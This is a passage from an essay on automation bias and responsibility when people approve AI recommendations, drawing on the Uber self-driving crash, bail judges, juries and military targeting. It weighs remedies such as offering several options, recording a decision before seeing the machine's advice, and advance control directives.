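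One of her examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 when an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down, not at the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

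Vasquez bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job and accident investigators said her distraction had caused the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. It was predictable that someone who had to watch a car drive itself for hours would stop paying attention, and Uber was better placed than Vasquez to do something about it.

Rules that make a person responsible without giving her time or information can create the same situation. If an English court bought software to summarise evidence and doubled each judge's caseload as a result, the judges would still be personally responsible for every error they had no time to find. An officer with 20 seconds to approve each target would be in a worse position. The victims' families would know whom to blame because she had given her approval, but she could not have prevented most of the mistakes.

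This seems to conflict with Albright's finding that recommendations give judges cover. Which happens probably depends on what people think of the machine. If they trust it, they will excuse someone who followed it and blame someone who overrode it and was wrong, which gives its users an incentive to approve everything. If they think of it as a mere tool, they will blame whoever was using it, which gives users an incentive to check, but only if their employers let them. Investigators could reduce both effects by asking how much time the person had, what she could see, and what happened to colleagues who said no.

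### Three ways to change the person's part

Shannon French and Lisa Lindsay (2022) propose that military AI should offer a commander several plans to choose from, instead of one to approve or reject. This helps because there is no default answer for her to accept. She has to compare the plans and decide, for example, whether a quicker strike is worth more danger to a village. But she can choose only from what is on the list, so it should always include not attacking. Ranking the options would also bring back much of the problem of a default answer, because many people would take whatever came first.

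The proposal is less useful to a jury, which chooses between only two verdicts. A system could set out the strongest case for each, but in an ordinary trial the lawyers already do that. The proposal might be more useful to a judge choosing a sentence.

Another remedy is to have the person record a decision before seeing the machine's advice. Smith's jurors could answer the five questions among themselves before looking at a model's answers, if they looked at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) used an everyday task to test this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, though participants liked them less.

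Recording a judge's decision before she sees the software's recommendation also shows how often the recommendation changes her decision. Suppose a judge decides 400 bail cases, and her first decision matches the recommendation in 320 of them. After seeing the recommendations, she switches to the software's answer in 60 of the other 80, so her final decisions agree with the software 95% of the time. That figure alone could mean that she and the software usually reach the same answer independently. The first decisions show that she switched in three-quarters of the cases where they disagreed. Switching may be good if the software is usually right, but the court would know how often it happened.

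Having people record their own decision before they see the machine's recommendation takes time, and those who expect the machine to correct them may not put much effort into their first answer. Some will also stick to that answer out of pride. Their decision is independent only if the evidence they rely on is also independent of the machine. An officer who writes down her view before seeing the recommended strike gains little if the same system has already labelled everyone near the ammunition store a fighter.

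Neither of these remedies works against a missile that will arrive in ten seconds. For such cases, Kate Devitt (2023) suggests an *advance control directive*. The idea comes from medicine, where people can write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would work out beforehand, with time to deliberate, what an autonomous system may do in given circumstances. Devitt argues that this process could make people responsible for actions that happen too fast for anyone to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

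The medical analogy has a weakness. A patient who refuses a ventilator in advance is deciding about her own body, and her consent is a large part of what makes the directive binding. The villagers whom a commander's directive puts at risk have not consented to it, so it has to be justified, as an ordinary order would be, by the care the commander took and the limits she set. Patients' written wishes also often fail to fit what happens, but doctors can then ask a relative. A missile defence system cannot consult anyone, so it needs a rule for situations the commander did not have in mind. Holding fire might be the right rule over a busy airport, but it might be the wrong one on a ship under attack.

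The right remedy depends on how much time there is to decide. An advance directive is the only one available when a decision takes seconds. It is a poor choice for a planned strike, because a commander with a day to spare has no reason to rely on what she thought last month. She can instead write down whether she thinks the store is worth attacking, and how much harm she would accept, before asking for options. A jury has days and can judge the evidence without a recommendation, so it is not obvious that it should receive one. The remedies can also be combined. Software will probably soon draft advance directives, if it does not already, and a commander who signs a draft has only approved another recommendation. She would have a better claim to have decided if she had first written down, without help, how many civilian deaths she would accept and for what purpose.
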